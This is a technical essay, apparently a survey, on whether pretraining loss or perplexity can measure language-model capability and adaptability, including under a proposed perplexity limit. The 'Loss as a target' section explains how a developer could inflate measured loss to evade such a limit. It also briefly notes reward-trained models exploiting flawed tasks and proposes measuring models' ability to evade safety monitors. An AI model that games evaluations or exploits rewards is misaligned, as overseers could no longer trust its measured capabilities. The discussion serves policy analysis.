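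If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the estimate does carry over. The sample is small, and restricting it to a single developer's models can change the result considerably, though 52% stays within the error bars in every variation Ivanov tried.

The release date is also a rough stand-in for post-training, because it picks up whatever else changed over those 18 months. If developers increasingly trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, that would inflate $c$. Two other features of the study would make $c$ an underestimate. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the sample leaves out the step from a model like GPT-4o to one like o1, which added many points without changing the loss. Developers were also free to improve their base models throughout. Under a limit,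 they would probably move researchers and processors into post-training, which could speed up progress at a fixed perplexity.

### Low loss and bad output

A construction in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2016) casts doubt on the assumption that a model with a low loss must be at least fairly capable. The paper studies models that generate images, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

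Let $p$ be a good language model and $q$ a program that produces random tokens. Build a new model that, for each document, uses $p$ with probability 1% and $q$ with probability 99%. Since the probability it gives a document $x$ is at least the share that comes from $p$, its loss on the document has an upper limit:

$$-\ln\left(0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right) \;\le\; -\ln\left(0.01\,p(x)\right) \;=\; -\ln p(x) + 4.6$$

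The mixture's total loss on a document is at most 4.6 nats higher than the good model's. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, about as much as OpenAI's models improved in eleven weeks at the slow rate. Yet when the mixture generates a document without a prompt, it produces noise 99 times out of 100.

A model can also generate good text despite a high test loss. For example, a program that recites documents from its training set produces perfect text every time but has an infinite loss on any document it hasn't stored.

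People rarely use a language model without a prompt, and a prompt largely fixes the mixture. Random tokens hardly ever form a sensible prompt, so once the mixture has read one, it gives almost all its weight to $p$ rather than $q$. With GPT-2 as the good model, "In", the first token of the passage about unicorns, has a probability of 1.69%, which is 849 times its probability of 0.002% under a random choice from the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This one token changes the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of noise to 8.6 to 1 in favour of GPT-2, a probability of 90%. If GPT-2 gives the next token a probability of 10%, the odds rise to about 43,000 to 1, and the mixture continues the text as well as GPT-2 would.

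The prompt rescues the model because it is much more likely under one part of the mixture than under the other. Suppose instead that both parts give each question the same probability, but the part with 99% of the weight answers wrongly and the other answers correctly. A user's question then leaves the weights unchanged, so the first answer is wrong 99% of the time. The extra loss on a document that contains the question and its correct answer is still at most 4.6 nats.

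Real base models contain something like this mixture, because web text includes careful answers, careless ones and lists of further questions. Post-training can shift the weight from one kind of continuation to another. Moving the good part of the mixture from 1% to 99% changes the loss by no more than 0.0046 nats per token on a document of 1,000 tokens, but it changes nearly everything a user sees. This helps to explain how one base model can support products with very different scores, and it means that the lower bound holds only for a developer who adapts the model competently. (Base models with equal loss can also differ in how well they respond to adaptation.)

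### Protein models

Protein language models provide a more direct test, because biologists often use their probabilities without any adaptation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to predict amino acids much as a language model learns to predict words. Researchers estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein by comparing the model's probabilities for the mutated and original sequences. They then check these estimates against laboratory measurements of how well thousands of mutated versions work.

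A protein model with a lower loss does not always predict the effects of mutations better. *ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among next-token models of up to 6.4 billion weights, the larger ones fitted natural protein sequences better, but a medium-sized one gave the best average predictions of mutation effects. The masked ESM-2 models show a similar pattern on ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 laboratory experiments, where the version with 15 billion weights does slightly worse than the one with 650 million.

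*Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why a protein model that fits its data less well can be more useful. Some sequences are common in the data because they work, but others are common because many related species inherited them or because biologists have studied those species heavily. A model that fits the data perfectly reproduces all of these patterns, whereas a somewhat worse model may smooth over the effects of ancestry and uneven study and more accurately predict which sequences work.

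Later work looked at individual proteins. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2024) found that fitness predictions were poor for proteins to which the model gave a very low or very high probability. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern and linked it to model size. Larger models tend to give natural proteins a higher probability, which pushes more of them past the range where predictions are best.

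Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 99.9%, leaving 0.1% for the other 19. Every mutation then looks about equally bad, and their ranking depends on differences between tiny probabilities that barely affect the loss. A model that gives the original 60% has 40% to divide among the others, so it can distinguish a harmless substitution from a fatal one more clearly, even though it predicts the natural sequence less well.

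The protein results show that a model can assign higher likelihood to the data yet be less useful when the distribution of the data differs from what the user cares about. They are weaker evidence about language models, because users mostly want competent text and the data contain a lot of it. Text data also have accidental patterns, such as legal notices that appear on millions of pages, and a model lowers its loss by learning them. But larger language models usually have both lower loss and better benchmark scores, and developers adapt them before anyone relies on them.

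### Loss as a target

Nobody in the comparisons so far had a reason to distort the test loss. A shared limit would give companies a reason to raise it. This is easier to game, because a company can raise the loss just by damaging its model, whereas lowering it honestly requires training a better one.

The standard example of a capable model with a high test loss is one that never writes the letter Z, and a less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose that tokens containing a Z make up 0.5% of the test text and that a company makes each one about 22,000 times less probable. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 10 nats and the average loss by 0.05, so a model that would have had a loss of 0.68 has a measured loss of 0.73. At the 2026 rate of improvement, that increase hides about four months of progress. The model can still read words with a Z and can do nearly any task by choosing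 other words.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan similarly objects that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening its models, and so evade a limit based on loss with almost no downside.

Kaplan's remaining objection would apply even if companies reported their loss honestly. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning, possibly on smaller base models. Kaplan considers this riskier because a model trained by reward learns whatever earns the reward, including ways of exploiting a badly designed task. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models more likely to act against people's intentions, even as their general ability grows more slowly.

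Larsen and colleagues list four challenges that Pachocki's article had already acknowledged: the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on, the omission of advances outside pretraining, and the unknown floor. They think the gap and the unknown floor matter only for deciding when to apply a limit, and that there are already good reasons to slow down.

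The omission of post-training is the most serious of the four, since Kaplan's figures and Ivanov's estimate both show how much test loss misses as a result. Mowshowitz likewise says perplexity misses at least half the picture. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes a limit incomplete but not harmful, unless it crowds out better rules. The example of GPT-4.5 and o3 counts against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't require one, since it refers to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

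Kaplan's alternative combines loss with measures of the fully trained model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies to check the figures for models that no one else can run. Both sides therefore agree that loss should be one measure among several, and disagree mainly about how far it can be relied on.

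One reason for keeping a loss limit is that it would register improvements in algorithms, which the most obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, would miss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, well below outside estimates. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power for this reason.

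A limit on how low a base model's loss may go would have little lasting effect if post-training can keep advancing without better base models. But if reinforcement learning eventually stops improving a given base model, the limit would hold back finished products too. Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build more capable systems under the same limit.

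They also worry that researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain models, and that a company that broke the agreement, or someone who stole the methods, could apply years of unused discoveries at once. Because post-training could continue, they expect this problem to be somewhat smaller under Pachocki's proposal than under a limit on all capabilities. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

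## Why adaptability is hard to read from the unadapted model

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same test loss but very different capabilities, mostly because OpenAI post-trained them differently. Two base models with equal losses can also end up with different capabilities after identical post-training, because one responds to it better. Test loss doesn't measure this difference, which is a serious gap in an intrinsic measure because Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model partly by its adaptability.

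A model's adaptability depends on the model itself, the adaptation method, the budget of data and computation, and the tasks. Test loss reflects only the model, so it can rank models by adaptability only if the ranking would be much the same for any sensible method, budget and set of tasks. Some theory gives reasons to expect this, but several experiments are evidence against it.

### Three exact meanings of adaptability

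One exact measure of adaptability is minimal adaptation loss, the lowest task error that a given method can reach from a given base model. It assumes that someone finds the best settings and doesn't account for how much data that would take. However, Bommasani and colleagues note that a tight limit on the adaptation's complexity can serve as a proxy for scarce data.

In 2020 William Whitney and colleagues proposed measuring the data directly. They choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and find the smallest number of labelled examples that brings the average error down to it:

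$$n(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,n : \text{average error after training on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

François Chollet's 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence* offers a third measure. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. For a foundation model, pretraining counts as experience, so a model gets less credit for quickly learning a skill that its pretraining already covered.

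These measures can disagree about the same two models. Suppose that models A and B have the following error rates after fine-tuning on one task:

| Labelled examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,600 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 3,600 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 8.2% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 8% |

Model A has a lower minimal adaptation loss than model B. If 10% error is good enough, B is more adaptable, because it needs 100 examples and A needs 1,600. If the task requires 7% error, A needs 10,000 examples and B never reaches it. Suppose that B's pretraining data included a million solved examples of this task and A's included none. A may well be the more efficient learner by Chollet's definition, but a hospital with 100 labelled records should still choose B.

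### Theory that links loss to adaptation

Arora and colleagues proved that pretraining loss limits minimal adaptation loss in contrastive learning. In the usual version of contrastive learning for images, a developer crops or recolours each picture to make altered copies, then trains the model to give copies of the same picture similar representations and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. The downstream task is to classify pictures with a linear probe.

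Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, set out what such proofs assume. Arora and colleagues in effect assumed that all pictures in a class produce the same range of altered copies, so that no one could tell from a copy which dog it came from. HaoChen and colleagues relaxed this in 2021, requiring only enough overlap to connect the pictures in a class. Their result has the form

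$$\text{downstream error} \;\le\; \alpha\left(L_{\text{cont}}(f) - \min L_{\text{cont}}\right) + \beta$$

where $L_{\text{cont}}(f)$ is the contrastive loss of representation $f$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap. With plenty of overlap within classes and little between them, both are small, and a representation with nearly the lowest possible loss must do well on the task. Without overlap, the formula guarantees nothing.

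Without overlap, two representations can have the same loss even though one separates the classes better. Suppose the model places two photographs of cats and two of dogs at the four corners of a square, with each photograph's copies at the same corner. The loss depends on the distances between the points, not on which animal is at which corner, so rearranging the animals doesn't change it. A straight line separates the cats from the dogs if the cats are on the left and the dogs on the right, but if the cats are at opposite corners, the best line gets only three of the four photographs right. Overlap would rule out the second arrangement by pulling the cats together. Saunshi and colleagues proved more generally that without overlap, and with many pictures and a short representation, some representation has the lowest possible loss but is hardly better than guessing on the downstream task.

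They also tested an artificial case in which each input is a list of values, all +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. An altered copy keeps those few and shrinks all the others by a random factor. Shrinking a value doesn't change its sign, so a flexible model can recover the whole original input and tell every input apart without learning which values matter, even though the alteration looks ideal because it disturbs only the irrelevant ones.

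| Representation | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Misleading, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model had the highest loss but by far the best accuracy of the three trained models. It is too simple to exploit the shortcut, so it can lower its loss only by relying on the useful values.

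The assumption of overlap also seems to fail for real photographs. Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 pictures in the same class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also tested models on pictures that each had a few random-looking pixels added to mark them. Two recent designs, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than the older ResNet but did little better than guessing on the downstream task, while ResNet did not use the extra pixels and did well. With the standard alterations and no extra pixels, loss and accuracy were related in a very similar way across the three designs. Contrastive loss can thus be a good guide to downstream accuracy among models trained in the usual way, even though the existing proofs do not explain why.

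Later theory takes the model's design into account. Saunshi and colleagues proved a useful bound for linear models in their artificial case. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, showed that a model of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when the training pairs are not diverse enough, no amount of data lets the contrastive objective recover the data's true structure unless the model's design restricts the solutions. A guarantee must therefore rely on facts about the architecture and training algorithm as well as the loss.

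### Coverage in language models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory for next-token prediction. They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a model attempts a task N times and a checker keeps the best answer. Earlier researchers had found that success at this strongly indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. The model has to give good answers enough probability for one to turn up within N attempts. Chen and colleagues count a response as uncovered if the model gives it at most 1/N of its probability in the data, and they measure the share of uncovered responses:

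$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right] \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi})}{\ln(N/e)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the data, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the model's excess loss over a whole response. The inequality shows that a small enough excess loss guarantees good coverage of the data. This helps with a downstream task only if the pretraining data contains good answers to it reasonably often.

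The guarantee is very weak for long answers because the excess loss adds up over every token. If the excess is 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has an excess of 10 nats, and guaranteeing that at most 10% of responses are uncovered would take about $10^{44}$ attempts. Chen and colleagues proved that next-token training usually gives much better coverage than this formula suggests, so we can't tell from the loss alone how good the coverage is.

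The ranking of two models by coverage can depend on the number of attempts, N. Suppose that model P has an excess loss of 1 nat on every response, while model Q has an excess of zero on 90% of responses and 10 nats on the rest. Both average 1 nat. With N = 2, the threshold is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so all of P's responses are uncovered but only 10% of Q's are. With N = 10, the threshold is 2.3 nats, so all of P's responses are covered, while 10% of Q's are still uncovered. Q is better for a user who can make two attempts, and P for one who can make ten.

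Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs and found that the loss improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than the loss did. Nobody can calculate coverage on ordinary text, because it depends on the unknown true distribution. Chen and colleagues do give procedures for choosing among a few saved versions of a model without calculating it.

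### Equal loss and unequal results after adaptation

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to hold the pre-training loss constant. They generated text from sources whose true probabilities they knew, including an artificial grammar, and trained masked language models until the loss was almost at its lowest possible value. They then trained linear probes to identify the grammatical categories behind each sentence.

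| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later adaptation | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table in the last row predicts perfectly by construction and has the lowest possible loss, yet it did worst on both tasks. A probe could identify the categories more easily from an ordinary model's representations than from the correct answers to the pretraining problem. At equal loss, larger models did better by 2.0% to 6.9%, depending on the source, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

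Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, which describes how little the loss changes when the model's weights change slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the deliberately harmed one 50.2%, and the harmed model's loss surface was more than twice as sharply curved. A tester can estimate the base model's flatness without any downstream task, so an intrinsic measure other than loss might provide some information about adaptability. But these were simplified datasets, and models trained on web text don't get close to the lowest possible loss.

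Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found large differences in how well models generalized after fine-tuning, without trying to harm any model. They trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, but never on the cities' coordinates. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The fine-tuning questions used cities from the Americas only or from the rest of the world only, and the test questions mixed the two.

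The pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Models with a lower loss did slightly better on average, and loss accounted for 17% of the variation in accuracy. This didn't help in choosing a model, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best, about as many as a random choice would have. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning didn't help either. The median model got 89% of those right, and models that failed the mixed questions did as well on them as models that passed.

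### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A base model with a lower loss can be worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The longer-trained version then scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. It scored about the same as a version trained on half as many tokens.

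They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. In experiments with models of 15 to 90 million weights, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the same noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights and damages some of what the model learned in pretraining. If another month of pretraining raises a base model's score by one point but makes fine-tuning lower it by two more points than before, the finished model is a point worse.

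The effect does not always appear. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, although the model forgot more of its other abilities. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable under fine-tuning but could make language models less stable. It also reports that the longest-trained of three versions of BERT had the lowest loss but worse accuracy on downstream tasks.

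Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate is the main reason models become more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights have a larger effect. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose when it fell. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion weights. The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small training runs and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens.

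Flatness might explain why this result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, whose models improved with extra training. Their models became flatter as training continued, whereas the OLMo and SmolLM3 models became sharper. A developer could not tell from the loss or the number of tokens whether a particular model is becoming flatter or sharper.

How much a sharp base model is damaged also depends on how developers adapt it. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a small learning rate preserved more of the base model's abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from pretraining data to instructions, or mixing some pretraining data into fine-tuning, also reduced the harm from overtraining. A developer might therefore prefer the shorter-trained model when switching abruptly to instructions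 but the longer-trained one when switching gradually.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only build on successful attempts, so a model's response to it depends on how often the model succeeds beforehand. Researchers measure this by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 200 and another in 1 out of 100,000. Both almost always fail on a single attempt, but pass@128 is about 47% for the first and 0.1% for the second.

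Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. Reinforcement learning on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%, although some repeats with other random seeds failed. The gains were smaller on harder problems. A model four times as large scored higher on these before and after reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining raised the gain substantially.

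Very little pretraining exposure to a new setting may be enough for reinforcement learning to extend a model's skills to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems, mostly in one kind of story setting. A second setting appeared only in the simplest problems. When the problems in the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 steps. The average loss would barely change with such a small difference in the data.

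Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that mastering the parts of a task is not enough either. In experiments with three small language models, some versions could carry out every step reliably but did not improve during reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on complete solutions made large gains possible. High scores after supervised fine-tuning can also mislead, because they may reflect simple or uniform training examples, according to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025).

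Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k generally predicted its results after reinforcement learning, so pass@k is a more useful guide to adaptability than the loss. But to measure pass@k, the tester has to choose a task, a prompt and a number of attempts. It predicts well because those choices specify much of what the loss does not.

### The comparison with solubility

Someone might object that adaptability is an intrinsic property, so an intrinsic test should be able to find it. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because of its molecular structure. By the same reasoning, whatever makes a model adaptable must already be in its weights.

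A model's adaptability is hard to read before fine-tuning, and Yang and Park have direct evidence for this. They took a model that generalised well after fine-tuning and trained two that generalised poorly to copy its internal representations, using ordinary pretraining text. After fine-tuning, the poor models scored 28% and 27% on the mixed questions, up from about 7%. When Yang and Park trained them to copy the good model's next-token predictions instead, the predictions became more alike but the scores stayed at about 7%. What made the good model adaptable was already inside it before fine-tuning, but copying its predictions, which are all that the loss measures, did not transfer it. Copying representations also helped in two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, but only when the representations came from the later layers.

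The conclusion does not follow, partly because solubility depends on the liquid. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so chemists report its solubility in a particular liquid at a particular temperature. Similarly, the weights of models A and B are fixed, but which model is more adaptable depends on how many labelled examples the user has.

A property can also have a basis in the model that nobody knows how to recognise. People knew that salt dissolves long before they knew anything about its structure. Yang and Park knew the true map of the cities, and they used a linear probe to test each model for signs of it before fine-tuning. The 10% of models that scored best on the probe included seven of the 15 that later did best. That is far better than chance, but most of the models the probe picked were poor. For models trained on web text, nobody has an equivalent of the true map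 to test for.

Trying to adapt a model gives better evidence, but a failed trial shows only that one method failed. Yang and Park also trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on these models produced good results on questions that mixed the two groups, but copying the representations of a model that had seen both groups together raised their scores well above chance.

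With enough trials, testers may learn to predict adaptability from the base model, much as chemists learned to estimate solubility from structure, but these predictions may not hold far beyond the methods already tried. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed a model's behaviour when the number of successful attempts was above a threshold and failed when it was below. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck. One formula fitted all thirteen training recipes in the study. It could predict the result of a recipe that lay between the others, but not of one with a lower learning rate or a different model size.

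## Direct measures that do not use the training objective

Yang and Park's copying experiment is one reason to measure a model's representations, or a specific ability, instead of the training loss. Researchers have proposed many such measures, mostly for image models, and since 2025 others have run harder tests on them.

### Joint-embedding models and effective rank

Direct measures are most needed for joint-embedding models, which include contrastive models and those trained by joint-embedding prediction. Their loss compares the model's representations only with one another, so it can fall even when the representations have shrunk into a few directions and lost most of their content. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) point out in *RankMe* that developers worked around this by training a classifier on labelled images for each setting they tried and keeping the setting with the best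 score. Developers without labels cannot do this.

RankMe measures how many directions the representations spread over. The tester runs about 25,600 images through the model and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of this matrix measure how far the data extend in each of a set of independent directions. RankMe turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ for numerical stability:

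$$\text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon$$

Suppose each representation is a list of four numbers. If the four singular values of the representation matrix are equal, each is 0.25 of their sum and RankMe is 4. If they are 97, 1, 1 and 1, RankMe is about 1.18. The ordinary rank of the matrix is 4 in both cases.

Rank matters because a linear classifier can only recombine the directions in its input. Garrido and colleagues show that the classifier's best training accuracy rises with the rank of its input, then levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. By that argument, a model with an effective rank of 300 has no advantage over one with 200 on a ten-class task.

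Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe, which estimates the effective rank of a model's representations, on 110 models from five training methods, using 11 image datasets. Within one method, models with a higher effective rank generally did better with a linear classifier. Choosing a training setting by rank instead of by labelled images lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by less than half a point on average. But a high rank was necessary, not sufficient, for good results, and on a dataset of cars the best model did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of a single method.

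### LiDAR

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *LiDAR* that the effective rank can change without any change in what the model has learned. In the example above, multiplying the last three directions by 97 raises RankMe from 1.18 to 4. A linear classifier could do that multiplication itself, so the classes are just as separable as before.

LiDAR counts only the directions that distinguish one input from another. The tester takes, say, 1,000 images and makes 50 altered copies of each, using the same alterations as in training. $\Sigma_b$ describes how the average representation varies from image to image, and $\Sigma_w$ how the copies of a single image vary among themselves. LiDAR applies the RankMe formula to the eigenvalues of

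$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Suppose four directions each have a total variance of 1.1. In two of them, 1.0 of the variance is between images and 0.1 is between copies of the same image. In the other two, the amounts are reversed, so those directions mostly reflect how each copy happened to be cropped. RankMe, computed over all the copies, is 4. LiDAR uses the ratios of between-image to within-image variance, which are 10, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so its value is about 2.1.

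Thilak and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare both measures with the accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs.

| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

For I-JEPA, which uses joint-embedding prediction, LiDAR put about 91% of pairs of models in the right order and RankMe about 79%. Part of LiDAR's advantage came from using altered copies of the images, since RankMe computed on such copies put about 88% of pairs in the right order (a Kendall's tau of 0.75). When Thilak and colleagues drew 20 combinations of settings at random, RankMe on altered copies had the higher tau, 0.90 against LiDAR's 0.84, but LiDAR still picked a better model.

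LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy for VICReg models with very long embeddings. Its values also depend on how a method makes its altered copies, so they are hard to compare across methods.

### Tests on more models

The original studies mostly compared runs that differed in a few settings. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven measures with accuracy on six datasets, using 260 published vision models. RankMe's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across all the models. Within a single architecture family, the correlation was much stronger, and it was significant in 23 of 24 cases.

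Much of that success may be due to size, because RankMe cannot exceed the length of the representation, and larger models within a family tend to have longer representations. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of two DINOv3 vision models whose accuracy is similar but whose RankMe values differ greatly because the larger model has longer representations. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the representation length, only one of the 24 correlations stayed significantly positive, and eight became significantly negative.

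The most reliable measure in their study was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to locate a point among the representations. A crumpled sheet of paper extends in three directions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to do better on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. For ResNets, one of the four model families, the relation was not significant on four of the datasets.

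*LeJEPA* (2025) describes a joint-embedding method whose training loss may be informative enough that no substitute measure is needed. Across many training settings, the loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with downstream accuracy. Rescaling raised the correlation to 0.99, but the best rescaling was chosen by testing several against downstream accuracy, so the higher figure partly reflects fitting to the accuracy it is meant to predict.

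*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) describes a case where both the loss and the direct measures were misleading. Kakati trained small LeJEPA models on artificial images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. The factors behind real photographs are unknown, but here Kakati could test throughout training how accurately a linear formula recovered them from the representations. In nine of ten runs, this accuracy fell abruptly and stayed down, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Eight of eleven label-free signals rated the runs that declined above comparable runs that did not.

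The saved version with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always came from after the decline had begun. Choosing it typically lowered readability by 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect. RankMe measures how evenly the representations spread, and they can spread more evenly while losing a factor that matters. The experiment shows that a measure can rank finished models well, as LeJEPA's loss did, and still fail to detect damage within a single run. It doesn't show how common such declines are, because the models were small and came from one image generator and a simplified training recipe.

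Effective rank is more dependable for detecting outright collapse, provided it is measured on the right data. In a joint-embedding text model described in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), the effective rank on held-out text fell to 1.57 while the training loss was still decreasing. On the training text it rose to around 500, which would have looked like an improvement to a tester who checked only that text. *SEEC* (2026), which covers models for photographs of the eye, found that one model used 73% of its available dimensions on held-out images but 12% on images from a clinic. It treats effective rank as a diagnostic and tests medical usefulness separately.

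### Estimates for one task

Transferability estimates rank pretrained models for a particular labelled dataset without fine-tuning any of them. A hospital could use them to choose a model for classifying its own scans, and wouldn't need to know which model is best in general.

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start from a model that already classifies images into some set of labels. Suppose it distinguishes dogs from cars, and the new task is to distinguish wolves from buses, with two labelled pictures of each. LEEP takes three steps:

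1. The tester runs the four pictures through the model. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for each wolf and 0.2 for each bus.
2. From these figures the tester works out how the old labels relate to the new ones. Of all the probability that went to "dog", 82% came from wolves. Of the probability that went to "car", 11% came from wolves.
3. The tester combines the two. A wolf picture gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.75, of being a wolf, and each bus gets the same probability of being a bus. LEEP is the average logarithm of these probabilities, here −0.29.

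In symbols, with $\theta(x_i)_z$ for the probability the model gives old label $z$ on picture $i$, and $y_i$ for the picture's new label:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(\sum_z \hat{P}(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\right)$$

A model that gave "dog" 0.5 for every picture would score −0.69, the same as guessing.

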